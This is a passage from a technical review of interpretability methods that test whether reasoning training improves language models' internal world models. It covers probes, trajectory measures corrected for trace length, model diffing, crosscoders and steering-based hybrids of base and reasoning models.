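Suppose the base model answers 55% of a set of questions consistently, while the hybrid model answers 60% consistently with thinking off and 85% with thinking on. Of the hybrid model's 30-point gain over the base model, 5 points appear with thinking off and the other 25 only with thinking on.

This split has some problems. The 25 points include any gain from training the model to write better traces. The base model might also have gained some of those points if the experimenter had asked it to work step by step. The developer may have separately trained the model to give short replies with thinking off, so the 5 points may not come from reasoning training. A model with thinking off can still write out its steps as part of the answer, unless the experimenter restricts the answer to a word or a number.

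The switch also usually works through text in the prompt, so hidden states may differ between modes before the model has written anything. Some of that difference may only encode which mode is on.

### Before, during and after the trace

An experimenter can measure a model at three moments, and each answers a different question:

- Before the trace, at the last token of the prompt, hidden states contain only what the model worked out while reading. This is the no-trace condition, and the best place to look for an improvement in the weights.
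- During the trace, hidden states show whether the model keeps track of the problem as it works. They also encode the text it has just written, so a probe may read the state of a chessboard from a sentence that describes it.
- After the trace, the hidden states and the answer show the combined result of the weights and the text. This is what matters to a user, but it is the hardest to attribute.

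Gjølbye and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how difficult a problem was, both before and during the trace. On programming problems, the best probes before the trace did about equally well on reasoning and non-reasoning models, but the best probes during the trace did worse on reasoning models. The same happened on satisfiability problems, where the best probes during the trace explained 16% to 33% of the variance in difficulty for reasoning models and 36% to 50% for non-reasoning models. So in these tests, reasoning training did not make difficulty easier to predict with a linear probe. But a model could encode difficulty poorly and still track the problem's state well.

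Each model normally writes its own trace, so hidden states read during or after the trace may differ between models because the text differs. To avoid this, one can feed the same trace to both models, as if each had written it, and compare their hidden states at the same tokens. Any remaining difference must come from the weights. Models built on the same base usually split text into the same tokens, so the positions line up.

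The choice of trace can still favour one model. A long trace full of second thoughts is typical text for the reasoning model that wrote it but unusual for its base model, which may represent it poorly for that reason alone. Experimenters can control for this by giving both models a trace from each and checking whether one model does better on both traces.

### Trace length as a confound

Reasoning models write longer traces than non-reasoning models, and both tend to write more on harder problems, so length can distort any measurement that covers the whole trace. The problem is clearest in studies of trajectories, the paths that hidden states follow as a model writes. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses the shape of these paths to predict how difficult a task is and whether the solution is correct.

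Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every tenth token, in five layers, and measured the directness of the path. If h_0, h_1, …, h_T are the recorded hidden states, directness is the distance between the two ends divided by the length of the path:

D = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / (‖h_1 − h_0‖ + ‖h_2 − h_1‖ + … + ‖h_T − h_(T−1)‖)

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a winding one is closer to 0. But longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else about them changes. A walker who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, for a directness of 0.1. After 400 steps, the distance is about 20 steps and the directness is 0.05.

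On programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for reasoning models, so their paths looked much more roundabout on harder problems. To see how much of this came from length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a regression for each model and layer, where N is the number of tokens in the trace:

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

The residual ε is a path's directness minus the directness predicted from its length. This residual was then correlated with difficulty, and a positive correlation means that harder problems produce more direct paths than expected for their length. The table gives the medians after correction.

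| Subject | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

For programming, correcting for trace length reversed the sign in all six reasoning models. The apparent wandering on hard problems was mostly an effect of longer traces. After the correction, reasoning and non-reasoning models differ clearly in programming, slightly in mathematics and hardly at all in satisfiability.

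Programming is also where the reasoning models had by far the largest advantage in ability, so success could partly explain their paths. Success alone doesn't account for the gap, because among correct solutions the median was +0.40 for reasoning models and −0.11 for the others. But the gap was much smaller among incorrect solutions, where the medians were +0.10 and 0.00.

The size of the effect also depends on how one corrects for length. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four corrections, and the gap in programming remained under all of them. But when they compared traces within bands of similar length, the models' values correlated at −0.62 with those from the main correction, so the two corrections tend to rank the models in opposite orders. They also measured how unevenly the paths bend. For reasoning models on programming problems, this measure's median correlation with difficulty ranged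 from −0.50 to −0.02, depending on the correction.

The figures for non-reasoning models are less certain still, because these models don't mark where their reasoning ends and their answer begins. Gjølbye and colleagues had to infer the boundary, for example from the first block of code. Using the whole output instead changed the correlations by an average of 0.09 for non-reasoning models and 0.01 for reasoning models. The largest change for a non-reasoning model was 0.22, which is more than the gap of 0.16 in mathematics.

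Measuring directness alone would have missed a difference between training methods. On programming problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had nearly the same corrected correlation between difficulty and directness, about +0.4. In all four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the trace statistically accounted for most of this link. In QwQ-32B, changes of strategy accounted for only 28% of it, and that estimate was not clearly different from zero.

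### Cycles in reasoning graphs

Minegishi and colleagues had earlier reported a more intuitive difference. They split each trace into lines, averaged the hidden states within each line, and grouped the averages into 200 clusters. Each cluster became a node in a graph, and each trace became a path through it. A path contained a cycle if it left a node and later returned to it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made about five such returns per problem, far more than its base model. Its graphs also had a larger diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two connected nodes. They interpret the cycles as a sign of rechecking and the larger diameter as a sign of broader exploration.

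They did not correct for trace length, and both measures should grow with it. Suppose a model moved at random among the 200 nodes, never staying at the same node for two lines in a row. A trace of 10 lines would contain a cycle about 17% of the time, and a trace of 50 lines more than 99% of the time. The number of cycles also rose from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, as one would expect if harder problems produced longer traces. A longer path also tends to reach more nodes, so the greatest distance between any two of them is likely to be larger.

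The choice of text also affects the measurements. Minegishi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without further training, on material from two datasets, and one produced more cycles and larger diameters than the other. The weights were the same, so these measures can change a good deal even when what the model has learned does not.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the difference in cycles remains after correcting for length. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* also found more local cycles after both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but length could explain that result too. Gjølbye and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation in hidden states, which is another rough measure of how widely a model explores. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between this number and difficulty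 fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after correcting for length. The difference in cycles will probably shrink too, though some of it may remain because reasoning models do go back and check their work.

A simple test is to shuffle the nodes within each trace and recount the cycles. Shuffling preserves the trace's length and how often each node appears, so only cycles beyond the shuffled count would reflect how the model orders its steps. Another option is to compare traces of similar length, as Furuya and Tanimura did for Qwen3-4B. Their measure of hidden-state change still helped distinguish right from wrong answers within each length band, although trace length alone was a competitive predictor.

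### Why a distinctive trajectory is not a world model

Even if these differences remain after every correction, they don't show that reasoning models have more coherent world models. Directness measures only how a model's hidden states relate to each other, not how they relate to the state of any domain. A model could follow a very direct path to an answer that contradicts its previous answer.

The graph nodes have a similar limitation. In Minegishi and colleagues' examples, one node groups additions, such as "22 + 66 = 88" and "20 + 64 = 84", and another groups sentences that begin with "Wait". A return to the addition node means that the model is adding again, perhaps with different numbers. The nodes seem to encode the kind of step, but testing coherence requires knowing what the model represents about the problem at that step.

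Gjølbye and colleagues also tried to find out what determines the shape of the path. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they removed nearly everything in the hidden states that a linear probe could use to predict difficulty. The corrected correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems stayed at 0.483. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model wrote had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. The shape of the path must therefore depend on something else, which nobody has yet identified.

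Trajectories could still be useful in a test of coherence if the experimenter knew the true state at each point. For example, if two orders of moves lead to the same Othello board, the model should end with the same representation of that board, whether each trajectory was straight or curved.

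## Finding what reasoning training adds to a base model

Comparing the weights or hidden states of a matched pair of models can show what changed between them more directly than the shape of a path can. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. If reasoning training improves a world model, the changes should include new or more accurate representations of the problem, not only new uses for representations the base model already has.

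### How many weights change

The simplest form of model diffing is to count the weights that changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared published models with the models they were trained from. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 training steps. Nearly every layer changed to a similar degree. When Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues repeated one training run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model solved 72.2% of a set of competition problems, against 69.8% for the model from the first run.

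The number of weights that reinforcement learning appears to change depends partly on rounding, so a low count does not by itself show that training leaves a model's knowledge alone and adjusts a small control system. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.02 must therefore change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is only 0.000003. Small updates can still add up if the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

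In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again, using a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Distillation left 2.8% unchanged in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity of the updates disappeared.

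*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that longer training also changes more weights. In the recount by Zhu and colleagues, 36% and 38% of weights were unchanged in two models trained unusually long on varied subjects, compared with 46% to 54% in three others from the same starting model.

The difference between the two kinds of training seems to depend more on how closely the training text resembles the model's own output than on the reward. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on selected samples of its own output, without reinforcement learning, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs smaller corrections when it learns from text it might have written anyway, whichever method its developers use.

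The location of the weight changes is more informative than their number. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. In the layer that Zhu and colleagues examined, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They also found that supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, while reinforcement learning left them nearly in place. This suggests that reinforcement learning works within the structure formed during pretraining.

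None of this shows whether the world model improved. When a model was trained from Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, 68.3% of its weights stayed the same, but more than four billion changed. A small change in the weights, like a small shift in the average hidden state, could make a model much better at tracking a chessboard, while a large change might not help at all.

### Features that only one model has

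To see what a model represents, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The directions are called features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It gives each feature j one strength f_j, which both models share, and a separate direction in each model:

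base hidden state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

reasoning hidden state ≈ f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

If b_j is close to zero and r_j is not, feature j appears to exist only in the reasoning model. If both are large, the models share it.

Crosscoders can make a shared feature look new, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes. Training often penalises long vectors, so a feature that contributes much less in the base model may end up with a b_j of zero even though the base model has it. Crosscoders can also miss features that are exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours shared features because each one helps to reconstruct both models.

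A feature that looks new therefore needs a further test, such as steering. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained a crosscoder on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, selected the features that most affected whether the reasoning model wrote "wait", and steered with them to see how its reasoning changed. Steering can show that a feature affects the model's reasoning, but a feature that controls "wait" concerns how the model conducts that reasoning. A new feature would be evidence of a better world model only if it encoded something about the problem, such as which piece is on a square.

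According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), research on fine-tuning mostly finds that it changes existing circuits rather than adding new capabilities, and that representations change mainly in the higher layers. Reasoning training is longer and broader than much of that fine-tuning, so it needs its own tests.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They collected 300 traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had another language model mark where it backtracked. They then fed the same traces to the reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the hidden states in layer 10. From each model they computed a steering vector:

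v = average hidden state shortly before backtracking − overall average hidden state

The most effective vectors came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and it worked about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score close to 0. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model already had a direction related to backtracking, and distillation seems to have connected it to a new behaviour.

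Several controls support this. Random noise and vectors from other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect, although noise did produce some extra "wait" tokens. The base model's vector also doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it probably encodes something more abstract.

It is less clear what the direction encodes. It was derived from the base model's hidden states as that model read traces from a model that backtracks, so it might represent that the text sounds uncertain or that a step looks wrong. If it represents that a step looks wrong, the base model can already check reasoning to some extent but doesn't act on it. However, the direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and backtracking also occurred when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues studied only one model and describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that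 distillation can reuse a representation, but not how much of reasoning depends on such reuse.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure how much. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only influences when it takes each kind of step. They did this separately for nine matched pairs:

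1. The reasoning model wrote traces for about 12,000 questions on many subjects. Venhoff and colleagues averaged its hidden states within each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but these had only 5 to 15, with at most three active in a sentence, so they sorted the sentences into broad kinds of reasoning step. Another language model named the kinds, for example "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".
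2. The reasoning model then solved 9,794 training questions. The base model read each solution, and the experimenters noted every token where it would have written something else. At each of these tokens, they used the autoencoder on the reasoning model's hidden state to label the kind of step.
3. For each kind of step c, they trained a vector V_c and a small network α that sets its strength. Where the models disagreed, they changed the base model's hidden state from h to h + α(h, c)·V_c. Training adjusted the vectors and their strengths to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.
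4. To answer a new question, both models process the same text. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the kind of step, the experimenters add the matching vector, and the base model writes the token.

The base model's weights stay the same throughout. The hybrid's score is the share of the gap in accuracy that it closes:

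gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.9% of the competition problems in MATH500, and the matching reasoning model solved 87.6%. The hybrid solved 75.7%, closing about half the gap between them.

The table shows results on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH500, and 1,000 more problems from the same source as MATH500. The ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) models are Qwen2.5 base models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Each ORZ model and its base model form a matched pair without distillation, which the comparison of trajectories lacked.

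| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
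| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 20% for QwQ-32B. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11%, but the twelve figures in the table average 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B raises the average to 10.7%, which may explain the difference. In the reinforcement learning pairs, the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens across the three tests.

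Removing parts of the method for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B showed that the vectors' direction, the kind of step and the timing all matter. The full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for ORZ-32B and made the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model.

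Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The near-zero result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is consistent with the backtracking experiment on the same pair of models, where steering the base model also failed. A base model can have a useful representation but lack the connections through which it would affect behaviour.

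### How much the hybrid can show

The results support the first half of that conclusion, but the 76% figure probably oversimplifies them. The two smallest reinforcement learning pairs recovered most of the gap on all three tests, but they had less to recover. ORZ-0.5B was only 9.3 percentage points better than its base model on MATH500. The larger two recovered only about half the gap on competition problems. On the further problems, ORZ-32B's base model scored 65.7%, the hybrid 80.6% and ORZ-32B 95.9%. Better representations or limits of the steering vectors could account for the remaining 15 points.

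The prompts may also have made the recovery look larger. The base and hybrid models were told only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but part of the gap may therefore reflect how the base model presents its answer. For ORZ-0.5B, 32% of the steered tokens on GSM8K were in the category "Answer Declarations". Giving the base model the same step-by-step instruction would show how much of the gap an ordinary prompt can close.

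The biggest problem is that the reasoning model supplies the timing. It reads the whole text and computes its own hidden states at every token, and these may track the problem better than the base model's do. Suppose the base model is about to write "7 × 8 = 54" and the reasoning model predicts 56. Their disagreement triggers a calculation vector at the token where the base model would go wrong. The vector doesn't contain the number 56, but the hybrid would not have added it if the base model had been right. The timing can therefore carry information about the state of the problem, even though the hybrid is meant to borrow only the knowledge of when to take each step.

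The interventions could in principle carry enough information to produce the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few of them. A solution of 500 tokens with 6% of them steered has 30 interventions, and 30 choices among 15 kinds of step can carry up to 117 bits, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. The base model is unlikely to decode an answer from these choices, because nothing trained them to encode one. It is much more plausible that the interventions help it notice mistakes. A stricter test would replace the reasoning model during the run with a small classifier that reads only the base model's hidden states. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the base model would also have to contain enough information to choose when to intervene.

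The second half of the conclusion, that distillation installs new kinds of reasoning, has weaker support. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for three of the pairs, solved about 61% of MATH500 on its own, 81.8% when steered towards ORZ-32B, and about 66% when steered towards R1-Distill-Qwen-32B or QwQ-32B. Because it reached 81.8% in one case, its lower scores in the other two don't show that it lacked the mathematics. The distilled model may use kinds of steps unfamiliar to the base model, or its way of writing may be harder to reproduce with a few vectors. Venhoff and colleagues accept that limits of their method could explain the low recovery.

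### A comparison closer to the state of the world

Backtracking and calculation steps concern how a model reasons. A comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) comes closer to what a model represents about a situation. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates a hidden state's average effect, across many texts, on the chance that the model will write each word now or later. The lens produces a list of words that the hidden state makes more likely, including words the model never writes.

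Researchers applied the lens to a production model and its base model. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While the production model was still reading the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same token. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the production model's words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum", so its hidden state distinguished the two situations.

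The base model could also recognise the danger, but words for it appeared only once the model began its reply. Training made the assessment available before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the set of representations the lens reads already exists in the pretrained model. When the experimenters removed the most active contents of this set, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

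This comparison improves on the hybrids because it shows a change in the no-trace condition. But like any comparison with a base model, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since training a helpful assistant would probably also encourage concern about a dangerous dose. The example does show that two models can give similar replies but represent a situation differently while processing a description of it, so comparing only their replies would miss the difference.

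### What model diffing can say about world models

The hybrid results limit how much of the accuracy gain requires a better world model in the weights. If a base model solves many more problems after a few well-timed interventions, it must already represent much of what those problems require, at least when it can write out its steps. The limit is loose because the reasoning model may supply some of the information through the timing of the interventions.

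Accuracy is also a poor measure of coherence, because a hybrid could match a reasoning model's score and still give different answers to two descriptions of the same problem. Venhoff and colleagues could test for this by scoring their hybrids on consistency and applying the same formula to those scores. Suppose a base model answers both descriptions consistently in 60% of cases, the reasoning model in 90% and the hybrid in 84%. The hybrid would then recover 80% of the gain in consistency, which would suggest that most of the gain came from better use of the base model's abilities. This result would apply only to coherence when a model writes a reasoning trace, because the hybrid writes one too.

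To test whether reasoning training improved the representations themselves, an experimenter has to pick something with a known true value at every point, such as the contents of a square on a board, and compare how accurately the two models represent it. The kinds of step a model takes don't show this, and neither do the nodes of the reasoning graphs. The label "Numeric Calculation Steps", for example, applies equally to a correct sum and a wrong one.

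## Reading the state of a problem from hidden states

Probes, the small classifiers that researchers used to find the board inside Othello-GPT, make that comparison possible. The experimenter trains a probe on the hidden states of each model in a matched pair and checks which probe is more accurate on new problems. Ruling out other explanations for a high score takes more care with models trained on a large part of the internet.

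### The procedure

1. Choose a domain where a program can work out the true state at every point, such as a board game, a logic puzzle or a planning problem.
2. Label the states. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, labels each step of a bracket-matching task with the number of brackets still open. Its label for arithmetic problems is the type of operation, which would be less useful here, because "addition" describes what the model is doing and leaves out the quantities in the problem.
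3. Record hidden states from both models at the same token, in several layers. The last token of the prompt gives the no-trace condition.
4. Freeze the model and train a linear probe. For a hidden state h, the probe computes p = softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b, so that the true label z gets a high probability.
5. Test the probe on N problems that it has not seen.

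The probe's accuracy is the share of these problems where its most probable label is the true one:

probe accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[most probable label for problem i = zᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

All hidden states from one problem have to go in the same set, either training or test. States from one trace resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them could score well on the rest by recognising the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four.

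To test a world model, a probe's labels should be the true state of the problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) instead uses the model's own eventual answer as the label for the hidden state at the last token before the trace. Such a probe can show that a model settled on an answer early, but that answer may be wrong.

### Controls

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another, used in the Othello-GPT experiments, is the same probe's accuracy on a network with random weights.

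A flexible probe may also learn the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to recover the labels from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They define selectivity as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

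A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The first layer may simply make the current word easier to identify. If a probe scores one point higher on a reasoning model than on its base model, the difference could have a similarly trivial cause.

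*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random tasks look nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe is a lookup table. Random word labels also make little sense when the target is a chess position. For such targets, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a better control, swapping whole sequences of labels between problems. In its parity task, probes with the true labels reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while those with swapped labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline.

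Shuffling the labels in a permutation test doesn't catch every problem, though. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart with 100% accuracy, and a permutation test confirmed that this wasn't due to chance. But each kind of reasoning had its own task format, and the differences in format explained the entire result. A probing experiment should therefore use the same format for every label.

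### Seven models before they write anything

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Two are pretrained models, the general base model and Qwen2.5-Math, which had further pretraining on mathematics. Two more are instruction-tuned versions of these. The other three are reasoning models. R1Distill is Qwen2.5-Math after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, SimpleRL is Qwen2.5-Math after reinforcement learning with GRPO, and OpenR1 is a distilled version of the instruction-tuned mathematics model.

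The models had four tasks:

- ZebraPuzzle gives clues about the residents of up to five houses and asks who lives in a particular one.
- MuseD gives statements such as "All S are Q" and asks how two of the terms are related, which takes between 3 and 25 steps of deduction.
- MATH consists of mathematical problems with candidate answers, some of them wrong.
- HaluEval asks factual questions that need little reasoning, and serves as a comparison.

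Each task had a true-or-false version and a multiple-choice version. ZebraPuzzle and MuseD also had three levels of difficulty, which makes 16 variants in all.

Zhang and colleagues gave the models each problem followed by a short query, such as "House 1" and "alice" between special marker tokens. A linear classifier then predicted the label from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Because the right label depends on the house and person in the query, they also trained the markers' embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and a small adjustment to the embeddings of ordinary tokens.

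The table shows probe accuracy before the trace, at the hardest level where there were several. The last two columns give the largest improvement, in percentage points, of any of the other six models over the base model.

| Task | Majority guess | Random network | Pretrained model | Largest gain, probe | Largest gain, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle, true or false | 50.00% | 52.20% | 60.25% | 2.05 | 30.05 |
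| ZebraPuzzle, multiple choice | 22.22% | 25.00% | 37.00% | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| MuseD, true or false | 50.00% | 51.72% | 92.44% | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MuseD, multiple choice | 25.00% | 35.28% | 89.08% | 3.44 | 15.92 |
| MATH, true or false | 50.00% | 53.70% | 64.90% | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 50.00% | 51.45% | 60.95% | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, true or false | 50.00% | 52.31% | 60.02% | 2.42 | 10.81 |
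| HaluEval, multiple choice | 50.00% | 51.13% | 60.81% | 4.22 | 32.15 |

In 13 of the 16 variants, the largest gain in probe accuracy was below 5 points. Some of these gains may be noise. With 2,000 test problems and accuracy around 60%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the best of six models could score about 1.4 points higher even if none had improved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement in written answers doesn't come mainly from representing the problem better at first reading.

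Mathematics is the exception, but the gains of 10.75 and 12.05 points may not come from reasoning training. The best of the six models could be Qwen2.5-Math or its instruction-tuned version, and Zhang and colleagues mention that reasoning models sometimes lost probe accuracy on MATH and ZebraPuzzle. Their smaller replications don't resolve whether reasoning training caused the gains. The largest gains on MATH were 4.15 and 1.85 points in the Llama-3.1-8B family, which had no mathematical version, and about the same, 4.50 and 1.90, in the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, which had one. The informative comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math and either R1Distill or SimpleRL, which were both trained from it.

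The gains in written answers probably overstate how much better the models reason. On HaluEval's multiple-choice version, written accuracy rose by 32.15 points, although choosing between two facts takes hardly any reasoning. The base model may have lost many points by not giving its answers in the required format.

In 10 of the 16 variants, a probe applied to the hidden states before the reasoning trace was more accurate than the written answers. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models have latent ability they don't fully use. That may be right, but the probe was trained on up to 20,000 labelled examples and the model had none, so the comparison favours the probe.

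### A shortcut in one of the tasks

Zhang and colleagues argue that the probe can't solve the tasks alone, since the random network's accuracy was close to that of the majority guess. The two were close on most variants, but on MuseD's multiple-choice version the random network scored 57.24% at the easiest level and 55.00% at the middle one, against 25% for the majority guess.

The likely reason is a shortcut. In a valid syllogism, a negative premise makes the conclusion negative, and a "there exists" premise limits the conclusion to some cases. The two easier levels contain only premises that the deduction needs, so one could usually pick the right type of conclusion by looking for "not" and "there exists", without following the deduction. The hardest level adds irrelevant premises, which make this shortcut unreliable, and the random network's score fell to 35.28% there. The pretrained model's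 perfect scores on the easier levels may reflect the same shortcut, so they aren't good evidence that it works through the deduction. Its score of 89.08% at the hardest level is more convincing evidence.

### Probe accuracy during the trace

Zhang and colleagues next split each response at its line breaks and trained probes on progressively longer portions. On ZebraPuzzle and MATH, probe accuracy rose as the response went on. It rose most and ended highest for the distilled models R1Distill and OpenR1, and rose much less for the non-reasoning models. On HaluEval, accuracy hardly changed. On MuseD, where the answer was already easy to read at the start, accuracy generally fell, most of all for the strong reasoning models.

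The first reading also poorly predicted whether the model would eventually answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the probe gives the right label a higher probability in a randomly chosen successful attempt than in a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 means the reading predicts success no better than chance.

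| Task (true or false, hardest level) | Instruct, before trace | Instruct, after trace | R1Distill, before trace | R1Distill, after trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| ZebraPuzzle | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

On MATH, the probability the probe gave the right label before R1Distill's reasoning trace had a correlation of only 0.05 with the probability it gave after the trace. In the instruction-tuned model, the correlation was 0.29. If R1Distill solved problems at first reading and then wrote out a justification, its early hidden states should have predicted its success far better than they did.

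### Swapping the traces

The rise in probe accuracy could come from the content of the trace, from the extra computation a longer text allows, or from differences in the weights. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model several texts to read after the problem. Some were traces written by the base model, the instruction-tuned model itself or R1Distill. Others were controls: a row of dots, a trace about an unrelated decryption problem, and up to five repetitions of the question. The dots and the unrelated trace were as long as the model's own trace.

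None of the controls improved probe accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't help. When the instruction-tuned model read another model's trace, its probe accuracy followed the other model's more closely than it followed its own usual course. Probes on the base model's hidden states also became more accurate when it read traces by DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy depends mostly on the meaning of the trace and little on the differences in weights.

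This is good evidence that a non-reasoning model can follow a reasoning model's work. It is weaker evidence that the two models' weights are equally good, because the experiment didn't test R1Distill on the instruction-tuned model's traces. If R1Distill's hidden states were more accurate on those traces than the instruction-tuned model's own, R1Distill's advantage would come from its weights as well as its traces.

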